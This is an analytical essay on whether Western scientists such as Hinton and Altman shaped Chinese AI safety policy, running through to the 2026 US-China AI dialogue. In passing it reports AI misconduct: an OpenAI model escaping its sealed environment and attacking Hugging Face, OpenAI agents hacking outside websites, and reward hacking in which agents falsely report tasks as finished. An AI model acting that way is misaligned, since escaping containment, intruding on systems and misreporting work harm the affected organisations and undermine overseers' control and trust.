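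Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected regulators to move toward more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can publish. She expected open source to survive for now because it makes other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She saw Xi's concern for safety as tied to his concern for stability. None of the three credited a foreign conference guest with the change.

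Arcesati's hint about "inherent" risks is weaker than it looks. Sheehan traces the phrase to the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a Chinese government-backed document of 2025, which counts flaws in models and algorithms and poor training data as inherent technical risks. Secondary risks are the consequences of misuse, both in the world and in people's minds. Under this definition, inherent risks include both an agent that resists being switched off and a chatbot that gives wrong answers because of bad training data. The framework does mention "catastrophic risks", but links them to misuse.

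### Where Xi's words came from

Most of the language that impressed foreign listeners had a history in China. Sheehan's notes cover much of that history, and *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) adds more. It is a collection of Chinese statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI. MIRI wants to show that China is willing to cooperate, so its selection favours statements that suggest this, but it gives dates and sources.

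| Xi's wording in July 2026 | Earlier Chinese use | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| AI "always under human control" | Ethics norms by a science ministry advisory committee, 2021; Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Sheehan |
| "Early warning and emergency response systems" | Zhang Jun, ambassador to the United Nations, on risk warning and response, July 2023 | MIRI |
| "Inherent and secondary risks" | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | Sheehan |
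| "Forestall loss of control" | Xi on future technologies in general, January 2026 | DigiChina |

Hinton told Long Teng, the vice minister of science and technology, that AI had to remain under human control. Long's ministry had published that idea four years earlier, through a committee chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Hinton may have made the idea more vivid or given Long a better reason to believe it, but he did not introduce it.

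Zhang Jun's remarks to the UN Security Council on 18 July 2023 were even closer to Hinton's fear. The ambassador said the world must stop AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse" and make sure that people can press the stop button at critical moments. Three years later Xi also compared AI to a horse, a fine steed that should gallop with speed and stability, but his speech did not mention Hinton's tiger.

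Zhang spoke five weeks after Altman's video talk in Beijing, so Altman could have influenced him. But Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the same Security Council meeting that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. Zeng had already signed the call for a pause in the development of powerful AI in March and the extinction statement in May. China's diplomats could have got their warning from him or from the general alarm of that spring. It is similarly unclear whether Altman influenced the Chinese government's statement in October 2023 that it supported UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. He had called for such a body in his June talk, but he was making the same proposal in capitals around the world.

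The Communist Party's leadership had also taken up AI safety before Hinton arrived. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee, at its most important meeting of the year, resolved to set up oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. The 2024 review in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* notes that the resolution put AI safety in the same class as cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. According to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the official study materials, which Xi co-edited, stressed preventing AI risks. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries over AI would bring a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores.

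Xi's sentence about loss of control is therefore poor evidence for Hinton's influence. Chinese officials had been saying most of it for years, so Xi would probably have been about as likely to say it if Hinton had not gone to China.

The remaining possible channel is Chen Jining, the Shanghai party secretary. He received Hinton in July 2025, sits on the Politburo with Xi, and presided over the ceremony where Xi spoke. Sheehan thinks Chen's interest in AI goes well beyond the conference and would not be surprised to see him take a major role in AI policy. But Shanghai's party secretary would be expected to preside at the city's own event, and no account describes Chen repeating anything Hinton told him.

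### Two visitors to the same conference

Paul Triolo and Alvin Wang Graylin, both fellows of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis in New York, went to Shanghai in July 2026 and came home with different impressions. They published them with two other writers in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026).

Triolo, who had also attended in 2025, saw a major change in thinking about safety since then. A leading AI safety researcher joked on the sidelines that Xi's safety comments "could have been written by me". Triolo wrote that loss of control, cyber operations and weapons of mass destruction had received less attention in Chinese discussion of *anquan*, but that this was beginning to change.

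His evidence is mostly about institutions. He concluded that China was dividing the work of an AI safety institute among many bodies, so foreign observers had been asking the wrong question when they spent two years looking for its equivalent of the British or American institute. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the testing tools. Its OpenCompass system covers hundreds of benchmarks and lets researchers compare successive models consistently. Researchers at Tsinghua University and at Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance work out which risks to test for. Zeng's group produced ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests that also covers autonomous agents and catastrophic, even existential, risks.

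Graylin met company leaders and people close to the regulators. He reported that the laboratories generally treated safety as compliance and that their developers found the existing rules burdensome. Officials were mainly concerned with information security, which in practice means keeping AI from producing politically sensitive content. He found little attention to the misuse of AI for weapons and almost none to loss of control in the laboratories, though some safety institutions were taking it up. He advised foreigners not to build proposals around loss of control, because such proposals were unlikely to succeed. He saw better prospects for joint work against criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

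Triolo and Graylin can both be right about what they saw, because Triolo's evidence comes mainly from people who evaluate and govern advanced AI, while Graylin's comes from people who build it or enforce the rules. Each also concedes part of the other's case. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand to test a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that its results automatically affect a regulator's decision. A country's safety research can therefore improve a lot without much change in how its companies operate.

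Triolo and Graylin disagree about what officials mean by *anquan*, and neither has strong evidence. Triolo relies heavily on Xi's speech and on specialists who would like the meaning to change. Graylin relies on contacts he does not name, and some of what he heard was lobbying. Several told him that American chip restrictions harm safety because laboratories short of computing power cut corners on testing. That may be true, but people who want the chips have a strong motive to say this to an American visitor.

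Other accounts suggest a third possibility, that official attention was moving from harmful content towards hacking and autonomous agents, without extending to loss of control in Hinton's sense, where AI takes power from people. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, told Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China’s AI Industry Is Growing Up* that he had seen more discussion of cybersecurity and of protecting critical infrastructure from the most advanced models. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) records that the China AI Safety and Development Association held a closed evening meeting on the subject on 18 July.

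Zhou Bowen is the best individual test of Hinton's influence, because he runs a leading laboratory and discussed benevolent AI with Hinton on stage in 2025. A year later he presented a plan to evaluate a model's abilities, safety and behaviour as an agent throughout its development and use. The plan develops Zhou's earlier ideas. His programme was already under way when he met Hinton, since he presented his 45-degree law and the SafeWork projects at the same session, and he had doubts about Hinton's own proposal.

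One closer match involves Altman, who offered the IAEA as a model to an audience in Beijing. Three years later, several people told Graylin, without being asked, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation along the lines of the IAEA. Graylin does not name them, so nobody can check whether any of them heard Altman, and a shared standard would require much less of a country than inspections would. Still, their support was the most concrete opening for multilateral cooperation that he encountered.

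### Other reasons for Chinese officials to worry

Lu attributes the shift to Chinese models catching up. She argues that when they lagged behind, officials thought the dangers of the underlying models were remote and regulated only the products built on them. With Chinese models close to the frontier, in her view, the dangers are nearer, and a country that wants to lead on AI governance has to address everyone else's concerns. The timing fits her explanation, since Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model that alarmed American policymakers, just as the conference began. Her account also explains why officials gave safety more weight in 2026 than in 2023 or 2025, when foreign guests were already warning them.

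Lu mentions the more than 200 researchers and former heads of state who signed a call for AI red lines in 2025, and says Chinese leaders have a growing incentive to show such people that they have the same concerns. If she is right, Western scientists may have influenced what Xi said because they were among the people he wanted to impress, whether or not they persuaded him.

Security incidents are another possible influence. OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets AI agents act on a user's computer, led several Chinese agencies to issue warnings, draw up standards and inspect cloud platforms, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. TC260, China's main AI standards body, set up a working group on AI safety, and a state-backed testing institution added frontier risks to its benchmark. TC260's later report on threats from agents dealt mostly with data leaks, agents that use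 tools without permission and failures that spread between systems. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* noted that the report also proposed limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which suggested some concern about losing control. Programs that misuse passwords probably did more to produce those rules than any lecture about superintelligence.

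In 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This attack is harder to connect with Xi's speech. Triolo cites it as a reason for regulating advanced models, and lists it among the issues that came up throughout the panels, closed meetings and private conversations at WAIC, the Shanghai conference that Xi opened. But neither Triolo nor the DigiChina specialists link it to what Xi said, and he had already raised loss of control in January.

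Chinese scientists had been making the argument for years. The Carnegie Endowment traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of them in the late 2010s, and credits Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, with building the institutions that followed. Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet. In June 2025, a month before Hinton's visit, Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people and called for attention to existential risks. Zheng Nanning, who joined the warnings at WAIC that July, had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, according to Concordia AI. It is not publicly known whether he raised loss of control there, but the briefing let him address Xi directly, an opportunity no Western guest at these conferences is known to have had.

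These explanations partly overlap with the foreign one. Chinese safety researchers read Western papers, sign joint statements with Western scientists and invite them to their forums, so some of what they tell the Politburo presumably came from abroad. In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment described a significant shift over the previous two years in how China's AI community discussed safety. That period includes the Beijing conference of 2023, the red lines dialogue of 2024 and the arrival of ChatGPT, and nobody can say how much each contributed. The shift was well under way a year before Hinton came to Shanghai, so he can at most have added to it.

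Foreigners who were not conference guests also made the case. In late April 2026 three researchers from American policy organisations went to China to discuss loss of control, as they describe in *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026). Their trip came less than three months before Xi's speech, while Hinton's came almost a year before it. The timing fits their influence better than his, but timing alone does not prove influence.

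The warnings' influence is harder to judge because the Chinese terms have broad meanings. "Controllable" has been a term of Chinese AI policy for many years. According to Sheehan, in the 2010s it expressed a vague idea that the state should control the technology, and officials now also use it for industrial machinery. "Loss of control" can likewise mean a factory system going wrong. "Emergency" is ambiguous too, and China's first technical guidelines on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with harmful content, along with data, cybersecurity and tampering with models. The guidelines were finished within months of Hinton's warning and could have covered an AI system that its operators could not stop, but they mention frontier risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

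Another Chinese institution, a major state-affiliated think tank, acknowledged that AGI might escape human control but rated the risk a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near term. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported this after Hinton's visit. The researchers understood the warning but disagreed about how soon it would matter, as LeCun had disagreed with Hinton in Beijing in 2023.

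The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports talks on catastrophic risk, but argues that the Party's political goals limit what Chinese scientists and companies can do, and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Agreement on the word *anquan* can hide this difference in what safety means.

### Richard Sutton's opposite message

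Chinese officials could have cited another Western researcher to dismiss Hinton's warnings less than seven weeks after his keynote in Shanghai. On 11 September 2025 Richard Sutton, the Canadian computer scientist who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, spoke at the Inclusion Conference on the Bund, a separate technology event in the city. He said that fear of AI is "exaggerated and stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit ...". The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) repeated the claim in its headline.

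Sutton based his case on four claims: the world has no consensus on how it should be run, people will eventually create true intelligence, that intelligence will surpass human intelligence, and power will naturally flow to the most intelligent agents. He called AI the inevitable next step in the evolution of the universe and told the audience to embrace it with "courage, pride and a sense of adventure". He proposed decentralised cooperation, which he thought more robust than a common purpose for humanity and its machines.

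Hinton would accept much of this. He too expects AI to become more intelligent than people and thinks the more intelligent party usually ends up in control. They differ over whether people should try to prevent it. Xi's demand that AI remain a tool under human control puts him on Hinton's side, but the Communist Party will not share power even with other parties, so it had reason to oppose handing power to machines without a foreign scientist's warning.

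Sutton was a regular guest at the Chinese conferences. With LeCun's reassurance in 2023, Chinese audiences had heard from famous Western scientists that superintelligence was dangerous, that it was a long way off, and that it was welcome. Whatever position Chinese policy took, some Western guest would have said something similar beforehand. A Chinese statement therefore shows Hinton's influence only if it shares something distinctive with him, such as his separation of safety methods from methods for making AI more intelligent. Xi called for openness and common rules but did not draw that distinction.

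### What regulators and laboratories did next

More Chinese activity on loss of control followed Xi's speech than had followed Hinton's. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, lists an issue from 10 September 2026 reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged the risk of losing control of AI, along with dangers from combining AI with biology. Two weeks later the newsletter covered a third version of the national safety framework. By mid-October ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department, and the newsletter was explaining how DeepSeek deals with "reward hacking", in which an AI agent earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the intended task.

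Sheehan had predicted that people throughout the Chinese system would use Xi's choice of words to promote their own projects in fights over regulation and in applications for large grants. Researchers who test for loss of control could now cite the president. A keynote by Hinton might help them a little by making their subject look respectable, but a grant committee will take far more notice of Xi. The attack on Hugging Face may also have had an influence, since people at WAIC were already discussing it in July.

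DeepSeek's work on reward hacking is alignment research in the strict sense, the kind Altman asked for in 2023. Any company that sells agents also has to do this work, because customers will not pay for agents that falsely report a task as finished.

The laboratories had done less by the spring of 2026. Concordia AI, which independently tests frontier models, found in its first-quarter report that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In an August update, it reported that its risk measures had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed an important threshold. This fits what Graylin heard, since a company that treats safety as compliance will work on refusing harmful requests long before it studies whether its model would resist being switched off. The failing is not particularly Chinese, though. The model that escaped was OpenAI's,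 and American laboratories have heard Hinton's warnings more often and for longer.

Nobody seems to have asked Chinese researchers, in a survey or systematic interviews, what foreign speakers changed in their work. The nearest thing to testimony is still the promise of more work on alignment that Zhang Hongjiang, Altman's host, made days after the 2023 talk. A good survey would cover when people at Chinese laboratories first took loss of control seriously and what persuaded them. It would have to include researchers who never attended the speeches, because otherwise a change of opinion that happened everywhere in 2023 could be mistaken for an effect of the speeches.

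## What the speakers, their companies and Washington did afterwards

Altman and Hinton both wanted their talks to lead to lasting cooperation. Continued contact is easier to verify than any influence their warnings had, because companies publish their access rules, governments announce agreements and conference organisers tend to name their guests.

### OpenAI and China after June 2023

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, but after the speech many Chinese developers kept using its models via the API, often through servers abroad. In June 2024 the company told them it would begin enforcing an existing rule on 9 July by blocking API traffic from places it did not serve. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu AI, a Beijing model developer, offered free or cheap use of their own models to customers who had to switch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, kept selling access to OpenAI models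 to business customers in China through its cloud service.

The block affected the safety research Altman had asked for, much of which needs only API access. For example, a researcher might send a model thousands of prompts designed to make it lie or give dangerous instructions, then study the answers. A student in Beijing who had taken up alignment after hearing Altman would have had to reach GPT-4 through an intermediary or study a different model.

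On 25 July 2024 Altman published an essay in the Washington Post, "Who Will Control the Future of AI?" He presented a choice between a world in which the United States and its allies spread AI's benefits and one in which authoritarian governments use it to keep and extend their power. He called for better protection of American laboratories against theft, more data centres and power plants, and clear rules on exports and foreign investment. Last, he asked for new international arrangements to set norms for AI, which he wrote would require the United States to engage with China and keep up a dialogue with it, and he repeated the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The essay kept the Beijing proposal, but as a short passage near the end of an argument about staying ahead.

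When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Altman called it impressive and welcomed the competition, while OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on the answers of OpenAI's models without permission. In February, during the AI summit in Paris, Altman said he would like to work with China. In March OpenAI sent the White House proposals for American AI policy that described DeepSeek as state-subsidised and state-controlled, and suggested that America's closest partners ban Chinese models that threatened privacy or security. In May Altman told a Senate committee that America's lead over China was not large.

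In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight language models, its first since 2019. A questioner in Beijing had asked about such a release two years earlier. Chinese researchers could now download the models and study their internals. Altman told reporters that month that he was worried about China and doubted that export controls on chips would be enough.

Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively suggested, in one line of *AI #193*, a November 2026 issue of his newsletter, that OpenAI might be moving back towards supporting those controls. OpenAI had announced no such change.

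On 30 November 2026 Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, each published a piece asking for more caution in developing AI, the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reported in *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Chinese experts answered them within days at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that development came first and that China should not hold back its industry unnecessarily. He favoured restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, preferred to follow the example of civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reporting. He did not want powerful people with an interest in the outcome to set the pace.

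The Hong Kong speakers still supported working with the United States on safety. Xue Lan, who chaired the forum and had signed the Shanghai Consensus with Hinton, said that AI systems had already begun to help build their successors. So in late 2026 Altman and senior Chinese advisers were still discussing the same dangers, but through published essays and press reports, and they disagreed about speed.

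### Contradiction or changed conditions

The charge of contradiction rests mainly on how Altman described China. In June 2023 he described it as a country full of talented people whose help everyone needed. Thirteen months later he presented it as the leading example of the kind of government that must not get ahead. If the danger was shared, as he had argued, safety work in Chinese laboratories became more important as those laboratories caught up. Yet in the same period OpenAI was making it harder for Chinese researchers to use its models, and it then asked governments to ban some of their employers' products, which left it badly placed to ask those researchers for help.

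On the other reading, Altman was responding to events. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft said they had closed the accounts of hackers linked to several governments, including two groups linked to China. A year later DeepSeek had nearly caught up, perhaps partly by copying. Altman had acknowledged in Beijing that great powers had their differences. He had not promised anyone access to OpenAI's models or said it did not matter who led the field, and he kept asking for dialogue.

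The dates support the second reading only in part. Chinese models still trailed when the essay appeared in July 2024, six months before DeepSeek's R1, so their progress can explain OpenAI's proposals of March 2025 but not the essay. Much of what had changed by July 2024 was in America. The US government had tightened its limits on chip exports in October 2023, and OpenAI wanted the government's help to build data centres and power supplies on a very large scale. An argument about beating China supported that request. The company had also dissolved the alignment team it announced in July 2023, which would have been the most likely sponsor of any joint alignment work with Chinese researchers.

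Altman also adapted his message to his audience. He praised Chinese researchers in Beijing, talked about working with China to an international audience in Paris, and stressed the AI race when he spoke to American politicians. Most executives do this, and it makes any one of his statements poor evidence of what he thinks.

A country can try to lead in AI and still want shared safety rules, just as the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while each tried to stay ahead of the other. So Altman did not abandon his Beijing proposal, but he weakened it somewhat by reversing its emphasis. His plan needed governments to trust that verified limits would apply to everyone, and a Chinese official who read the 2024 essay could reasonably suspect that the limits were meant to preserve an American lead.

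### Hinton after Shanghai

Hinton's position on China changed much less. In September 2025 he told the Financial Times that China took the existential threat seriously and that many of its politicians were engineers, who understood it in a way that lawyers and salesmen did not. He said his Politburo hosts had invited him to talk about this threat, which the official account of his meeting with Chen Jining had left out. He also repeated his argument for sharing safety methods. When the interviewer asked whether people could trust China, he called that a secondary question and asked whether they could trust America or Mark Zuckerberg.

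That answer will not satisfy anyone who worries about Chinese power, but it follows from his premises. If the alternative is extinction, what kind of government prevents it matters less. Like his Shanghai argument, the answer holds only if extinction is likely enough to outweigh everything else. His judgement of Chinese leaders is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he formed it in meetings where his hosts had every reason to be attentive. Graylin came home from Shanghai a year later with a much less hopeful impression.

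In October 2025 Hinton signed a public statement, organised by Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. This went further than his Shanghai keynote, in which he compared AI to a tiger and said the only option left was to train it. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two of the small group of Chinese scientists who had joined Hinton in the Track II dialogues, also signed. Their signatures are some evidence that those contacts lasted, and better evidence than a return visit to a conference would be.

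He was still talking to Chinese audiences at the end of that year, when he discussed maternal instincts at TMTPost's event. He did not return to the Shanghai conference in 2026. He was 78 by then and his back makes long journeys difficult, so his absence is weak evidence of his opinion of the hosts.

### BAAI on the Entity List

On 25 March 2025 the US Commerce Department added BAAI to the Entity List, along with dozens of other Chinese organisations. It said BAAI had acquired or tried to acquire American products in support of China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models for defence purposes. BAAI said the decision had no factual basis and asked the department to withdraw it. The department did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot assess the accusation.

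The listing restricts goods, software and technology, so anyone sending BAAI an American chip needs a licence, wherever the sender is based. The export rules don't cover public information, and they count a talk at a conference open to anyone interested as making information public. An American professor can therefore give a keynote for BAAI, by video or in person, and take questions. The Entity List is separate from the Treasury's sanctions lists, which block payments, so it does not by itself stop a speaker from accepting a plane ticket.

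The risk begins after the talk, if a speaker helps BAAI's engineers with an unpublished training method or sends them code that is not public. Either may be an export of technology without a licence. A professor whose work is all published has little to worry about. Someone from a frontier laboratory knows trade secrets, and the laboratory's lawyers would probably advise against the trip even if the talk itself were legal. The listing therefore most discourages the people Altman's plan depended on.

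Western researchers continued to speak at Chinese AI conferences after the announcement. Bengio and Sutton were at BAAI's conference ten weeks later, and two American Turing laureates, Diffie and Barto, spoke at the next one.

Their subjects differed from those of 2023. Diffie discussed how AI could help test cryptographic systems, and predicted that by 2050 or sooner machines would do everything and people would be unable to manage without them, according to *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference*. He was optimistic about people and machines coming to understand each other. Barto thought reinforcement learning would be central to AI systems that improve themselves. The short report of the opening does not mention Hinton's fear that such systems might take control, but other speakers may have raised it in the programme's sessions on AI "self-evolution".

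### Who comes now

The BAAI conference attracted a little over 200 experts in both 2023 and 2026, but the Western guests changed a great deal. The table compares the guests named in reports or programmes for those two Beijing conferences and for Shanghai in 2026. It includes policy specialists who attended but may not have spoken.

| Kind of guest | BAAI, June 2023 | BAAI, June 2026 | WAIC, July 2026 |
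|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of Western frontier laboratories | Sam Altman, OpenAI | None named | None named |
| Scientists from those laboratories | Yann LeCun, Meta; Christopher Olah, Anthropic | None named | None named |
| Academics and independent scientists | Geoffrey Hinton; Stuart Russell; Max Tegmark | Whitfield Diffie; Andrew Barto | Yoshua Bengio; Richard Sutton; Gilles Brassard; Omar Yaghi; John Hopcroft |
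| Heads of other companies | David Holz, Midjourney | None named | Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico Medicine; Vincent Boinay, L'Oréal China |
| Policy specialists | None named | None named | Paul Triolo and Alvin Wang Graylin, Asia Society; Samm Sacks, New America |

Reports name only the more famous guests, so an engineer from Google or Meta may well have sat on a panel in 2026 without any journalist noticing, though journalists would have noticed the head of a laboratory. BAAI was still advertising Altman as a past guest three years later, which suggests that it had no more recent executive of his standing to name.

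The Entity List cannot be the whole explanation, because it does not cover WAIC. *Global Business Leaders Share Views on the Future of China's AI Sector* (Peng, Ning and colleagues, 2026) includes comments from nearly 30 company heads on the opening day in Shanghai. The international ones were Zhavoronkov, whose American firm uses AI to develop drugs, Boinay, who runs the French cosmetics company's business in China, and the head of a South Korean robotics firm. All three had projects in China and praised its industry or described their work there. None of them builds general AI models. Comments on safety were often about robots. For example, the founder of Keenon Robotics asked for a way to assess humanoid robots under WAICO.

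Commercial interest probably explains part of the difference. Insilico and L'Oréal sell or develop products in China, while OpenAI and Anthropic refuse customers there. In September 2025 Anthropic, whose researchers took part in 2023, also barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from its services, even if those companies are based elsewhere. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic now have little business to do in Shanghai and would face awkward questions in Washington if they went. ChatGPT was also new in 2023, so Altman would have drawn a crowd almost anywhere.

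At least one Chinese conference has still listed an OpenAI speaker. PR Newswire's *OpenAI资深研究科学家、Transformer联合作者Łukasz Kaiser领衔，2026 奇点智能技术大会北京站正式官宣* (2026), a press release of 28 August, announced Łukasz Kaiser as the main speaker at a developers' conference in Beijing on 20 and 21 November. Kaiser is a senior research scientist at OpenAI and one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. CSDN, a Chinese network for programmers, and a research institute organised the event, which is separate from BAAI's. His appearance remains unconfirmed, since the release predates the conference. As a research scientist, he could explain OpenAI's methods but could not commit the company to anything.

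Large totals can hide this loss of decision-makers. WAIC's 432 foreign speakers in 2026 were a little over a quarter of the 1,568 experts whom the Shanghai government counted. "Foreign" includes guests from Malaysia, Russia and Brazil as well as the West, and the total counts speakers on robot vacuum cleaners and speakers on loss of control equally. City News Service's *WAIC 2026 Signals Top-Level Endorsement for China's AI Ambitions* (2026), published just before the opening, forecast more than 1,400 international guests, a figure that evidently includes many people who did not speak. The 11 winners of major prizes presumably include Andrew Yao, who is Chinese. Hopcroft, an American Turing laureate, gave only a video address, in which he encouraged young researchers to stay curious about intelligence, according to the Shanghai government.

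WAIC therefore gives Western scientists a larger audience and a more varied set of colleagues than before. But attendees no longer have much chance of hearing the head of an American frontier lab say publicly what he or she would do if a Chinese lab agreed to the same limits.

### The official dialogue between Washington and Beijing

While laboratory heads withdrew from the conferences, the Chinese and US governments began to discuss AI with each other. Officials had met once before, in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular series followed. In September 2026 the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations in the United States. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary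 Scott Bessent led the talks.

Later that month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up an ongoing dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The Chinese foreign ministry called the dialogue the China-US AI Dialogue and said the next exchange would take place in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead.

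Bessent described the American aims in a speech on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted a direct way for them to warn each other of serious incidents. Testing before release was a demand in the Shanghai Consensus, and human control was Hinton's main theme. China's public summary did not list these topics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week before the talks were due to begin in earnest, neither government had announced who would staff the warning channel, what would count as an incident or what a government should do after an alert.

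The channel's usefulness depends on details such as which incidents must be reported. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers while trying to complete a test, Beijing would see an intrusion from an American address. Washington might stay silent if it had promised to report only "serious" incidents and regarded this one as a technical fault, and China might then mistake the fault for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on this danger. In the same article, the fund manager Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count.

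The best source on the Chinese side's thinking is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to the state broadcaster. It expected the two governments to discuss three topics. The first was a shared scale of AI risks, which would have to settle what model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. The second was rules for reporting incidents, which would set deadlines, the information to share and consequences for a government that did not report. The third was bringing in other countries. The commentary was more specific about reporting than anything the two governments had announced. It was not an official agenda, but 玉渊谭天 had talked to people close to the Chinese negotiators.

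Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that both men wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi wanted closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said that it must always remain under human control. Bessent said in an interview that the two leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included that agreement.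 Only the American side has described it, so it would be easy to disown.

Competition continued throughout. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, including chips that Chinese companies rent remotely. Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow regulation that stifles the technology. Altman took a similar position in his 2024 essay, in which he wanted dialogue with China from a position of strength.

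It is unclear whether the separate working session took place in November. Wallstreetcn reported that on 8 October, when a reporter asked when the new dialogue would first meet, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman told the reporter to ask the responsible department. The Taiwanese newspaper later gave the date as 27 November, and Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin commentary published three days before that date, described the session as upcoming. Neither is evidence that the teams met. AI was on the agenda when the leaders spoke on 19 November, but their conversation was not the detailed exchange that the September agreement had promised.

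None of these accounts of the dialogue mentions BAAI, WAIC, or the speeches by Altman and Hinton, and they point to more recent causes. The Straits Times article and LaRoche both cite the OpenAI agents that had hacked into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. Those failures were a main argument for a hotline, three years after Altman's 2023 request that China help build a system for verifying that others were developing AI safely.

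Experts may still have contributed to the official dialogue. The Chinese commentator interviewed a former OpenAI engineer, a California state senator and leading participants in Track II talks between the two countries, and found them more hopeful than a few months earlier. Hinton, Yao and Xue joined similar dialogues, though the commentator does not say which talks these sources had attended. If Western scientists helped prepare for the official dialogue, it was more likely through the small meetings, which produced agreed texts, than through the keynotes.
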